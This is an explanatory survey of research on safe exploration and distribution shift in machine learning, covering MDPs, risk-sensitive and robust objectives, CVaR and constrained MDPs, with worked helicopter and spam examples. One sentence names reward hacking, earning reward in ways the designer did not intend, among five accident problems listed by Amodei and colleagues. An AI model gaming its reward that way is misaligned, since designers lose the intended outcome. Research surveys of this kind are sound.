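# Safe exploration and distribution shift in machine learning research before 2016

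## The two problems and the concepts needed to state them

Safe exploration and distribution shift are research problems in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs improve through data or experience. Safe exploration is the problem of letting a program learn by trial and error without doing damage that no later learning can repair. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a program learned from and the data it receives in use. The practical problem is judging how far to trust the program when the data differ. Researchers in operations research, control theory and statistics had worked on these problems well before "AI safety" became the name of a research area in the mid-2010s.

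A robot helicopter illustrates safe exploration. It has to try control movements to learn which ones keep it in the air, but a bad movement can crash it and end the learning. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings illustrates distribution shift. It does badly on noisy recordings, but the more serious problem is that it is often highly confident in its wrong answers, so a user who relies on the confidence score may get no warning. Amodei, Olah and colleagues described this problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), and some of them had seen it in their own systems.

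### Learning by trial

The usual model of making decisions in sequence is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the learning program, or agent, is in some state and takes an action. It then receives a numerical reward and moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with the reward $k$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The return is random because actions and state changes can be random. Ordinary reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, looks for the policy with the highest average return, called the expected return.

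As a simple example, suppose a helicopter has three states: high, low and wrecked. It earns 1 for each step spent high, 2 for each step spent low (perhaps because its camera sees more), and nothing once wrecked, which is permanent. In the air it can hold its altitude or descend. Descending from high takes it to low, and descending from low wrecks it. Holding is safe when high, but when low a gust wrecks the helicopter with probability 0.01 at each step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying high forever returns $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. Staying low has an expected return $V$ that satisfies $V = 2 + 0.9 \times 0.99 \times V$, so $V$ is about 18.3. The best policy when starting high is therefore to descend once and stay low, for an expected return of about 17.5.

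That policy also has a 63% chance of wrecking the helicopter within 100 steps. The calculation is correct, because a wreck loses only the rewards that would have followed it, and discounting gives distant rewards little weight. A designer who dislikes this result has to change the objective or constrain the policy.

So far the probabilities have been assumed known. A learning agent starts without them and has to explore, which means taking actions to learn their effects rather than because they currently look best. The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, takes the action with the highest estimated value most of the time, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it picks an action at random. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and two actions to pick from, a toy helicopter that flies low will descend at random on one step in twenty. It lasts about 20 steps on average and has less than a 1% chance of surviving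 100. The random descents continue in each new helicopter, even after the agent's estimates rank descending last, because the random choice ignores the estimates.

Before its first crash, the agent is even worse off, because it has nothing that marks the descent as bad. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain that an agent exploring at random has to visit an undesirable state before it can label the state undesirable, so avoiding such states completely requires knowledge from outside the agent's own experience. One visit may not be enough. They note that a method published by Geibel and Wysotzki in 2005, which learns the probability of ending in an error state, needs repeated crashes or bankruptcies to estimate it. Similarly, the convergence theorem for Q-learning, a standard algorithm from 1989, holds only if the agent keeps trying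 every action in every state, which for a helicopter would mean crashing endlessly.

Textbook exercises tend to hide the difficulty of safe exploration by letting the agent recover from its mistakes. In one, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. It loses 1 point per step and 100 for stepping over the edge, after which it returns to the start. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Q-learning finds the shortest route, right along the edge, but keeps falling off because it takes random steps that its value estimates don't account for. A related algorithm, Sarsa, includes the random steps in its estimates and learns a longer path away from the cliff. Sarsa earns more during learning, although Q-learning's route would be better without the random steps. Both algorithms can keep learning after a fall only because the agent returns to the start. Most exploration theory similarly assumes ergodicity, meaning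 that every state can be reached from every other. This assumption fails for a helicopter that crashes, because it can't return to its earlier states.

More sophisticated exploration is not necessarily safer. Amodei and colleagues point out that the algorithm R-max treats untried actions as promising, and that a strategy which follows one coherent plan for a long time could do more harm than scattered random moves. Engineers often prevent accidents with a hard-coded override, such as a rule that makes a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. However, even a little prior knowledge can make exploration much safer. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs to know very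 little about tigers to see that the book is safer.

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies with a high expected return in problems where it is also important to keep performance reasonable or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Safety during learning and safety during deployment are different demands, because an agent may crash fifty helicopters while learning a policy that never crashes. In the helicopter task of the 2009 Reinforcement Learning Competition, for instance, the organisers scored performance after the learning phase. García and Fernández's survey sorts methods into those that change the objective and those that keep it but change how the agent explores. Only some methods in each group protect the agent while it is still learning.

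### When the new data differ

A speech recogniser or spam filter learns from labelled examples, each pairing an input $x$ (a recording or an email) with an output $y$ (the words spoken or the label "spam"). The training distribution $p_0$ gives the probability of each pair in the data used for learning, and the test distribution $p^*$ gives its probability in the data the system meets afterwards. Textbook methods assume that the two distributions are the same, which justifies using an error rate measured now to predict the error rate later.

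The assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution often fails. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a sophisticated spam filter that takes a few years to build, by which time the spam has changed. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) singles out two causes. One is that conditions differ from place to place or change over time. The other is biased data collection, as when social scientists survey students at their own university because they are easy to reach.

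The possible remedies depend on which part of the distribution has changed. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each output given the input, stays the same. Amos Storkey's opening chapter in the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues uses smoking and lung cancer as an example. A public smoking ban changes the population's smoking habits but not the risk of lung cancer for a person with given habits (Storkey ignores passive smoking).

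In label shift, the frequency of each output changes but the distribution of inputs for each output, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same. Sebastian Raschka's textbook *Machine Learning Q and AI* describes a spam filter trained on mail that is half spam and then used on mail that is only 10% spam. Suppose the filter correctly gives a message an 80% chance of being spam in the training mail, which is odds of 4 to 1. In the real inbox, the prior odds of spam drop from even to 1 to 9, so the message's odds fall to 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%. An epidemic can have the opposite effect. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes that a patient with the same symptoms can be more likely to have a disease during a pandemic than before it.

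The rule itself can also change, which many authors call concept shift or concept drift. In an example from the same medical survey, doctors would have labelled certain hazy patches on chest X-rays as bacterial pneumonia before 2020, but might label them as COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. A model trained on the earlier labels then gives the wrong answer on an image exactly like those it learned from. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered this the hardest kind of shift that anyone had tackled. They judged it impossible at the time to solve cases where the rule and the input frequencies change together.

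These terms are not fully settled. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues found six other names for distribution shift in general. They also found a definition of covariate shift that was the opposite of the usual one, because it had $p(y \mid x)$ changing. They proposed linking each kind of shift to the direction of causation. In their proposal, covariate shift applies to problems where the input causes the output, as when a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and label shift applies to problems where the output causes the input, as when a disease causes symptoms.

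Knowledge about causes matters because the data may not show which kind of shift has occurred. Suppose someone has only unlabelled new mail and sees that suspicious words have become rarer. There may be less spam (label shift), or people may be sending a different mix of messages, with each kind as likely to be spam as before (covariate shift). The message from the earlier example is spam with probability 31% under label shift and 80% under covariate shift, and the unlabelled mail is consistent with both. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) likewise concludes that, in its setting, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Amodei and colleagues call the covariate shift assumption untestable and consider this a particular problem for safety, since a system that relies on it could fail silently.

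### One identity for both problems

If $p_0$ and $p^*$ are known, a single line of algebra turns an average over one into an average over the other. For any quantity $f(x)$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[f(x)] = \sum_x p^*(x)\, f(x) = \sum_x p_0(x)\, \frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}\, f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\!\left[\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}\, f(x)\right].$$

Importance weighting gives each training example a weight equal to its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it.

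Suppose 10% of recordings are noisy in training and 50% are noisy in use. The recogniser gets 5% of words wrong on clean audio and 40% on noisy audio, so its average error in training is 8.5%. A noisy recording gets weight 0.5/0.1 = 5 and a clean one 0.5/0.9, about 0.56. The weighted average over the training recordings is then 22.5%, the error rate in use. The calculation assumes covariate shift and requires some noisy recordings in the training set. If there are none, as for the recogniser trained only on clean audio, $p_0(x)$ is zero where $p^*(x)$ is not, and the ratio is undefined.

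The identity also applies to the helicopter, because a new policy causes distribution shift by visiting different states from the old one. Let $x$ be a whole run of states and actions. The transition probabilities of the MDP appear in both $p^*(x)$ and $p_0(x)$ and cancel, so the weight is the product, over all steps, of the new policy's probability for the action taken divided by the old policy's. Researchers can therefore use logged flights to estimate a new policy's performance before flying it.

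The weighted estimate can have high variance. If the old policy chose between two actions by coin toss and the new policy is deterministic, each step multiplies the weight by 2 or 0. After 20 steps, a logged run has a weight of either 0 or about a million, and only about one run in a million has a nonzero weight. Amodei and colleagues warn of the same problem for shifted inputs, where the variance is very large or even infinite unless $p_0$ and $p^*$ are close.

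### What "with probability at least $1 - \delta$" means

Many results in this literature take the form "with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the policy is safe" (or the error is below some bound). The probability is over the random draw of the data. Suppose a helicopter completes 100 independent test flights without a crash. If its true crash rate were 3% or more, this would happen less than 5% of the time, since $0.97^{100}$ is about 0.048. An engineer can therefore report a crash rate below 3% using a procedure that gives a wrong answer at most 5% of the time. That 5% is $\delta$, and the 3% is the bound on the crash rate itself.

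Certifying a rate below one in 10,000 at the same confidence would take about 30,000 clean flights, so rare disasters are hard to rule out by testing. An algorithm that issues many certificates as it learns must divide $\delta$ among them, because the small chances of error add up. Every certificate also depends on its assumptions. If the test flights took place in calm weather, the 3% bound does not apply to storms.

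### From the 1970s to the definitions of 2016

Operations researchers studied risk in MDPs before reinforcement learning researchers did. The earliest such work that García and Fernández list is from 1972, when Howard and Matheson replaced the expected return with the expected value of an exponential function of the return, which can penalise variability. In reinforcement learning, Clouse and Utgoff let a human teacher step in and supply an action in 1992, and Heger published a version of Q-learning in 1994 that judges a policy by its worst outcome.

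Research on distribution shift developed mostly separately from research on safe exploration. Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in 2000. The NIPS machine learning conference held a workshop on the subject in 2006, and the resulting book introduced the term "dataset shift" in 2009. García and Fernández proposed the classification in their August 2015 survey because safe reinforcement learning had no established one. Moreno-Torres and colleagues had made much the same complaint about dataset shift in 2012.

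Amodei and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, listed safe exploration and distribution shift among five problems concerning accidents in machine learning. The other three were harmful side effects, reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designer did not intend) and the oversight of systems whose work takes too many resources to check often. Unlike those three, safe exploration and distribution shift can be problems even when the designer has written down the right objective.

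"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines safe exploration as ensuring that exploratory actions do not have "negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploration". This definition permits some harm if the agent learns enough from exploring. For distribution shift, the paper assumes plenty of labelled data from the training distribution $p_0$ and little or none from the test distribution $p^*$. The model should often perform well on $p^*$ and also "[know] when it is performing badly", so that it can act conservatively or ask a person. One proposed experiment separates these two requirements by training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset, then checking whether its confidence matches its accuracy on noisy and accented speech, even where that accuracy is poor.

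They called safe exploration "arguably the most studied" of their five problems, and referred readers to existing reviews for most of the detail.

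## Objectives that count bad outcomes and wrong models

The low-flying helicopter maximises expected return despite a 63% chance of a wreck within 100 steps. Researchers who proposed other objectives were concerned about two kinds of uncertainty, which García and Fernández call inherent uncertainty and parameter uncertainty. Inherent uncertainty comes from chance in the world. Someone who knows that a gust wrecks a low-flying helicopter with probability 0.01 still can't say when the gust will come. Parameter uncertainty comes from possible error in the model, since the 0.01 is itself an estimate and the true figure might be 0.03. More data reduces parameter uncertainty but not inherent uncertainty.

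A gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.99 and loses 1000 otherwise is enough to compare most of the objectives. Its mean is 89, so an agent that maximises expected return chooses it over a guaranteed 80.

### Penalising spread

Howard and Matheson's objective of 1972, known as exponential utility, gives a policy with return $R$ the score

$$U_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big] = \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(R) + O(\beta^2).$$

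The right-hand side comes from expanding the exponential and then the logarithm as power series. When $\beta$ is negative, variance lowers the score and the agent is risk-averse. García and Fernández define positive $\beta$ as risk aversion, but a few lines later they give the formula above, in which positive $\beta$ rewards variance. This report always uses negative $\beta$ for risk aversion.

The gamble has a variance of 11,979. With $\beta = -0.001$, the expansion gives a score of 83.0 and the exact formula gives 80.2, so the agent is almost indifferent between the gamble and a sure 80. With $\beta = -0.01$, the expansion gives 29 and the exact formula gives −540. "Mean minus a variance penalty" is a fair description of exponential utility only when $\beta$ is close enough to zero for the stakes involved. When $\beta$ is strongly negative, the rare loss dominates the score, which approaches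 the worst outcome as $\beta \to -\infty$.

Discounting makes the agent less averse to risk as a run goes on. If the first reward is $r_0$ and the return from the next step on is $R'$, then $e^{\beta R} = e^{\beta r_0}e^{\beta\gamma R'}$, so the agent judges the rest of the run with the parameter $\beta\gamma$ instead of $\beta$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its aversion to risk falls to a tenth after 22 steps. Under the best policy, the agent may therefore take a risk late in a run that it would refuse in the same state early on. García and Fernández list this time-dependence among the reasons why reinforcement learning researchers made little use of exponential utility. Another was the lack of algorithms that learn from experience without a model of the transition probabilities, although Borkar derived a variant of Q-learning for finite MDPs in 2001 and 2002.

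A more direct approach is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean, as Markowitz did for investment portfolios in 1952, or to maximise the mean under a limit on the variance. But variance increases with good surprises as well as bad ones, so an agent can behave absurdly, turning down money because it has already been lucky. Suppose a coin toss pays 0 or 10, after which the agent can accept or refuse a further 5. Accepting every time gives 5 or 15, with a variance of 25. If the designer limits the variance to 10, the only deterministic policy that meets the limit accepts the 5 after losing the toss and refuses it after winning.

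The example also shows why the problem is hard to compute. Dynamic programming, the standard way to solve an MDP, works backwards from the end and picks the best action in each state by looking only at what can follow. But here the right choice after a win depends on what the agent would have earned after a loss. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that maximising the mean under a variance limit is NP-hard in some cases and strongly NP-hard in others. No known algorithm solves NP-hard problems in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and strong NP-hardness means that the difficulty persists even when all the numbers involved are small. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposed a new method for total reward over a fixed number of steps, on the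 grounds that there was still no efficient one.

Hardness results concern finding the best policy, but it may still be possible to find a good one. Di Castro, Tamar and Mannor tried this in 2012 with policy gradients, which adjust a policy's parameters step by step in the direction estimated from simulated runs to improve the objective. They tested the method on a portfolio that could include an asset that is hard to sell and might default. García and Fernández report in their survey that maximising the expected return gave a risky policy that earned more than the one with a variance limit. A third policy, trained on the Sharpe ratio (the mean return divided by its standard deviation), almost never bought the risky asset, which they treat as a reason to avoid the ratio as an objective.

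### Judging a policy by its worst outcome

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, ranked policies by their worst possible return instead of their expected return. In one example, the first policy has an expected return of $311 + 2\gamma$ but can return as little as $44 + 2\gamma$, while the second always returns $310 + 2\gamma$. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the first policy because its expected return is higher by 1, even though it can return 266 less than the second.

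Heger's algorithm, $\hat{Q}$-learning, changes one line of Q-learning. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and landing in $s'$, it sets

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow \min\Big(\hat{Q}(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a')\Big).$$

The estimates start high and can only fall. A single freak transition lowers an estimate for good, however many ordinary ones follow.

The worst-case criterion gives a sensible answer for the toy helicopter. Staying high returns 10 for certain, while descending could return as little as $1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$ if a gust strikes at once. But if a gust at high altitude could wreck the helicopter with a probability of one in a million, every policy would have the same worst case, a wreck on the first step, and the criterion would no longer distinguish flying high from flying low. Most real environments have this problem, because something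 terrible is nearly always possible.

In 2003 Gaskett tested $\hat{Q}$-learning on a grid beside a cliff, where the agent did not always move as intended. García and Fernández report that he found this pessimism extreme enough to do more harm than good. He instead valued the next state by a weighted average of the values of its best and worst actions. With equal weights, the algorithm was as pessimistic as Heger's, although the agent sometimes reached the goal. Heger had already proposed a milder criterion in 1994, which ignores bad returns if their probability is below a chosen level.

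Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998), in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, found a smoother way to move between the average and the worst case. Q-learning works by correcting its estimates with the temporal difference $\delta$, the gap between what a step turned out to be worth and what the agent had expected:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

Their version multiplies the surprise $\delta$ by $1-\kappa$ when it is good and by $1+\kappa$ when it is bad. At $\kappa = 0$ this is ordinary Q-learning, and as $\kappa$ approaches 1 the algorithm approaches the worst-case criterion. With $\kappa = 0.5$, a bad surprise moves the estimate three times as far as an equally large good one.

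For the one-step gamble, the estimate settles where the weighted surprises balance, which is at 89 for $\kappa = 0$, about 68 for $\kappa = 0.5$ and about −77 for $\kappa = 0.9$. An agent with $\kappa = 0.5$ would therefore take the sure 80. Its valuation of 68 is also the ordinary mean of a gamble whose chance of loss is 2.9% instead of 1%, so caution about chance can look like distrust of the model. *Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning* (2014), a later paper with the same title, makes the general point that applying a utility function to temporal differences amounts to changing the rewards and the transition probabilities.

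Neuneier and Mihatsch tried the method on investment in an artificial stock market and developed the theory further in 2002. *Risk-Sensitive Compact Decision Trees for Autonomous Execution* (2019), which uses the algorithm to train a trading agent, notes that it converges under the same conditions as Q-learning. This is an advantage over exponential utility. However, the learned values are no longer true expected returns. García and Fernández object to this, and add that values learned under a conservative criterion may make the policy too pessimistic.

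### Measuring the probability of failure directly

All the objectives so far are functions of the return, so they reflect only the harm that the reward function includes. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, objected to measuring harm this way. In a chemical plant, the return is the plant's yield, and they considered it inappropriate to include a penalty for an explosion that could kill people in the same quantity. A large negative reward for explosions would make the agent avoid them, but the designer still wouldn't know how probable an explosion was.

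They instead marked certain states as error states and defined the risk of a policy as the probability that a run ends in one. To make this risk learnable by standard methods, they gave the agent a second signal, which is 1 when a run ends in an error state and 0 at every other step. The undiscounted sum of this signal over a run is either 1 or 0, so its average across runs is the probability of failure. The agent can estimate this average the same way it estimates the expected return.

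The user sets a limit $\omega$ on this risk. The algorithm maximises $\xi V - \rho$, where $V$ is the expected return, $\rho$ is the risk and $\xi$ is a weight. It starts with $\xi = 0$, which gives a policy of roughly minimum risk and shows whether any policy can meet the limit. It then raises $\xi$ in small steps, relearning the policy each time, until the risk exceeds $\omega$. If the return and the risk have the same discount factor, maximising $\xi V - \rho$ is equivalent to maximising the return with a penalty of $1/\xi$ for entering an error state, so the procedure is in effect a search for the right size of penalty. It is a heuristic, and Geibel and Wysotzki could guarantee convergence for a fixed weight only under restrictions. They warned that the algorithm can oscillate otherwise. The limit on risk is a special case of a limit on a separate cost, which has its own theory.

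They first tried the method on a six-by-six grid with error states along two edges, where 21% of moves went in a wrong direction. With the risk limit set at 0.13, the minimum-risk policy stayed within the limit in all 25 harmless squares and had an average value of 0.442. The policy that ignored risk had a value of 0.46 but exceeded the limit in two squares.

In a more realistic test, the agent controlled the outflow of a tank that fed a distillation column. It had to keep the outflow near a set rate and the tank's level within bounds over 16 steps of random inflow. With a 10% chance of failure allowed, the learned controller's squared deviation from the set rate was 0.020, compared with 0.048 for a solution that Li and colleagues computed from a model in 2002. But the learned controller could react to the tank's level, while Li and colleagues' solution was a schedule fixed in advance. When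 Geibel and Wysotzki learned a fixed schedule too, its squared deviation was 0.062, so most of the gain evidently came from feedback.

Geibel and Wysotzki also used the tank to test Neuneier and Mihatsch's algorithm, which reweights temporal differences. For each of the many values of $\kappa$ they tried, it learned to hold the outflow at the set rate, whatever happened to the level. That policy earns the best possible return on every run, with no variance, so no amount of risk aversion about the return would favor a different policy. The test is a little unfair because the reward left out the overflow, but a designer who forgets to penalize some kind of damage has the same problem.

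Because the method needs repeated failures to estimate the risk, it suits a simulator, or equipment that is cheap to break.

### The average of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a compromise between the mean and the worst case, and came into machine learning from finance. The CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. For the gamble at the 5% level, the worst 5% consists of the 1% chance of losing 1000 and 4% out of the 99% chance of winning 100. The average is

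$$\frac{0.01 \times (-1000) + 0.04 \times 100}{0.05} = -120,$$

so the sure 80 wins easily. At the 100% level CVaR is the mean, 89, and at 1% it is −1000. The gamble loses to the sure 80 at every level below 55%.

Value at risk, an older measure, is the return at the edge of the tail. The gamble's 5% value at risk is 100, because the loss has a probability of 1% and lies entirely inside the tail. By that measure the gamble is better than the sure 80, and would be even if the loss were a million. CVaR depends on how bad the returns in the tail are, which is the main argument for using it where rare disasters matter.

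Over many steps CVaR has the same trouble as variance: an action's effect on the tail depends on what the agent has already earned, so ordinary dynamic programming fails. A formula that Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, give in its form for rewards offers a way round this:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_z \Big( z - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(z - R,\, 0)\big]\Big).$$

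For the gamble, the best $z$ is 100. The expected shortfall below 100 is $0.01 \times 1100 = 11$, and $100 - 11/0.05$ is again −120. For a fixed $z$, the problem is to minimise an ordinary expectation, the average shortfall below $z$. An agent can do that by dynamic programming if its state includes a running total of its rewards, as Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011. Their method is correct, but the running total can take any value, so even a small MDP becomes one with infinitely many states.

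Policy gradients avoid the large table. In the versions published by Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014) and by Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015), the learner simulates many runs, finds the cut-off for the worst 5%, and makes the actions in those runs less likely in proportion to how far each run fell below the cut-off. Chow and Ghavamzadeh tested theirs on a problem of deciding when to stop and accept a cost, and Tamar and colleagues trained a Tetris player. These methods guarantee only a local optimum. They also waste most runs, since only 5% fall in the tail, and the learner has to experience bad outcomes, at least in simulation, to learn from them. In 2010, Morimura and colleagues had instead learned the whole distribution of returns and calculated the CVaR from it, but García and Fernández note that this had worked only on a very simple MDP with 14 states.

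### When the transition probabilities are wrong

None of this helps if the model itself is mistaken. A robust MDP replaces each estimated set of transition probabilities by a set of candidates, and seeks the policy with the highest expected return under the worst candidate. Iyengar, and independently Nilim and El Ghaoui, showed in 2005 that a modified Bellman equation (the equation that dynamic programming solves) finds it:

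$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of candidate distributions over next states when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. One can picture an adversary who picks the most damaging candidate each time the agent acts.

Suppose the engineers know only that the probability of a wrecking gust at low altitude is at most 3%. In the worst case it is 3%, and the value of flying low falls from 18.3 to $2/(1 - 0.9 \times 0.97)$, about 15.7. Descending from high altitude then returns about 15.2, which still beats the 10 from staying high. The robust policy therefore flies low, even though the agent would have only about a 5% chance of surviving 100 steps at that gust rate. The policy would stay high only if the upper bound on the gust probability were above 11%. A robust MDP protects against underestimating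 the danger, but it doesn't make the agent any more averse to known danger.

The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum for every state and action, which is right only if the adversary's choice in one place doesn't restrict its choices elsewhere. Uncertainty of this kind is called rectangular, and real uncertainty often isn't. For example, a helicopter might have to fly through two gaps in a ridge, with the wind blowing from either the west or the east for the whole flight. A west wind causes a crash at the first gap with probability 0.1 and at the second with probability 0.01, and an east wind does the reverse. Whichever wind blows, the helicopter survives with probability $0.9 \times 0.99$, or 89%. The equation lets the wind change direction between the gaps and gives $0.9 \times 0.9$, or 81%. If another route had an 85% chance of survival, a planner using the equation would wrongly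 choose it.

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that without the assumption, finding the best robust policy is NP-hard and the policy may need to remember its history. Memory is useful because a pilot who meets rough air at the first gap can infer that the second will be calm. They also showed that the problem remains tractable when the uncertainty is independent across states but can link the actions within a state, though the best policy may then have to choose actions at random. Mannor, Mebel and Xu had found another tractable case in 2012, in which only a limited number of the probabilities can deviate from their estimates along one run.

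### Why caution about chance and caution about the model coincide

The two literatures turned out to overlap heavily. In its dual form, CVaR is the lowest mean that an adversary can reach by multiplying the probability of each outcome by a factor between 0 and $1/\alpha$, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1. At the 5% level, the largest factor is 20. In the gamble, the adversary raises the chance of loss from 1% to 20%, and the mean becomes $0.8 \times 100 - 0.2 \times 1000 = -120$, the same figure as before. An agent that maximises the 5% CVaR therefore behaves as if its model might understate the probability of any bad outcome by a factor of up to 20.

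Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, extended this to MDPs. They let the adversary multiply each transition probability along a run by some factor, as long as the product of the factors over the run never exceeds $1/\alpha$. The worst expected return under this limit equals the CVaR of the return, because this product is a single weight on the whole run that lies between 0 and $1/\alpha$ and averages 1, and those are exactly the weights in the dual form.

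It matters that the adversary has one budget for the whole run. Osogami had shown in 2012 that robust MDPs with rectangular uncertainty match a different measure, which applies a risk criterion separately at every step. The two measures give different values for two of the gambles in a row at the 1% level, where the adversary can multiply a probability by at most 100. If it can use that factor at each step, both gambles lose for certain and the agent values the pair at −2000, although a double loss has a true probability of one in 10,000. With one budget for the run, the adversary can make the first gamble lose but has nothing left for the second, so the value is $-1000 + 89 = -911$. Exponential utility also has a robust counterpart, in which the adversary is penalized for departing from the model instead of being limited by a fixed budget.

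Chow and colleagues tested the link between risk and robustness on a 64-by-53 grid with 80 obstacles, where a vehicle moved in a random direction 5% of the time. They computed one policy to minimize expected cost and another to minimize CVaR at the 11% level. Then they moved each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.5 and ran each policy 400 times. The expected-cost policy hit an obstacle in over 120 runs and the CVaR policy in 5. On successful runs, the CVaR policy's average cost was only 4% higher (18.9 against 18.1).

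This is a striking result for so small a sacrifice, but the theorem doesn't fully explain it. The guarantee covers errors that multiply the model's probabilities, and since multiplying zero still gives zero, it applies only to events that already have some probability in the model. An obstacle that moves causes collisions in places where the model had none. The CVaR policy probably succeeded because it kept its distance from obstacles in general, and a designer can't rely on that to protect against every kind of error. Both policies also came from a known map, so the experiment tests safety in use and doesn't show how an agent could learn the map safely.

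### From small grids to deep reinforcement learning

After 2015, neural networks replaced tables of values in most reinforcement learning, and the older objectives returned as parts of larger systems. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) applies worst-case reasoning to agents that learn from a fixed set of past data and can't try anything new. Its principle is to "behave as though the world was plausibly worse than you observed it to be", with a parameter that sets the degree of pessimism. Pessimism helps because an agent that chooses the action with the highest estimated value tends to choose one whose value it has overestimated, and with fixed data it can't discover the mistake.

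*Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (2023) makes robust MDPs easier to combine with existing methods by estimating the worst transition probabilities and then training an ordinary algorithm against them. Its cliff example considers all distributions whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) is at most a fixed bound. For each state and action, the worst of these distributions shifts as much probability towards the cliff as the bound allows. For the toy helicopter, a bound of 0.02 would let the gust probability rise from 1% to about 3.6%.

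*DROP* (2024) develops Neuneier and Mihatsch's idea of weighting bad surprises more heavily, deriving its update rule from a probabilistic model of success and failure. The correction is proportional to $(1 - e^{-\beta\delta})/\beta$, where $\delta$ is the surprise and $\beta$ is now positive. With $\beta = 1$, this expression equals 0.63 for a surprise of +1 and −1.72 for a surprise of −1.

Besides the theorem on robustness, Chow and colleagues proposed a dynamic programme for CVaR that kept track of a risk level between 0 and 1 instead of an unbounded running total. It seemed to solve the problem for every risk level at once, and many later papers built on it, including work on motion planning for automated vehicles. Eight years after the proposal, Hau and colleagues showed that the programme can return the wrong policy no matter how finely one divides the risk levels.

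In a small example, a coin toss sends an agent to room A or room B, and the agent maximizes CVaR at the 50% level, which is the average of the worst half of its outcomes. Room B gives a reward of 60. In room A, the agent can take a sure 40 or toss another coin for 0 or 100. The worst half of its outcomes averages 40 if it plans to take the 40 and 30 if it plans to toss, so taking the 40 is better.

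In the dual form, the agent commits to a plan and the adversary then chooses how much weight to put on each room. The worst weighting for "take 40" puts all the weight on room A, and the worst for "toss" puts half of it there. The dynamic programme reverses the order, so the adversary must fix the weights before the agent chooses. No single weighting is worst for both plans, so the adversary has to compromise. Its best choice puts five-sixths of the weight on room A, which gives both plans a value of 43.3. The programme therefore overstates what the agent can achieve, and it may return the toss because the two plans appear equally good.

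Hau and colleagues found that the decomposition is still correct for evaluating a fixed policy, and that methods that track the running total are unaffected. The collision counts from Chow and colleagues' grid are also still valid, since they came from simulated runs, and only the claim that the policy was optimal must be dropped.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, asked whether a better algorithm could fix the approach. They traced the error to cases in which the adversary's choices at different steps can't all belong to one consistent reweighting of whole runs. They also constructed an MDP in which no single policy that chooses actions based on the state and current risk level is optimal for every starting risk level. Training one agent and adjusting its caution afterwards therefore fails in general, whatever the algorithm.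 They advise choosing the risk level first and training a policy for that level alone.

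## Limits on a separate cost

Geibel and Wysotzki limited the probability of explosions in the chemical plant instead of including explosions in the return. Operations researchers already had a general theory for such problems, the constrained Markov decision process (MDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. Each step in a constrained MDP produces a cost as well as a reward. The agent maximises its expected return while keeping the expected total cost at or below a limit $d$. The cost can measure crashes, fuel, staff hours or anything else the designer can count, and several costs can each have their own limit.

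### The best policy and the price of the limit

Suppose an agent makes a single choice. Action A gives a reward of 10 at a cost of 1, action B gives a reward of 4 at no cost, and the expected cost may be at most 0.2. An agent that picks A with probability $x$ has an expected reward of $4 + 6x$ and an expected cost of $x$. The best choice is therefore $x = 0.2$, which gives an expected reward of 5.2. The only deterministic policy within the limit is to pick B, which gives a reward of 4. A constrained MDP may therefore have no optimal policy that is deterministic, although an ordinary MDP always has one.

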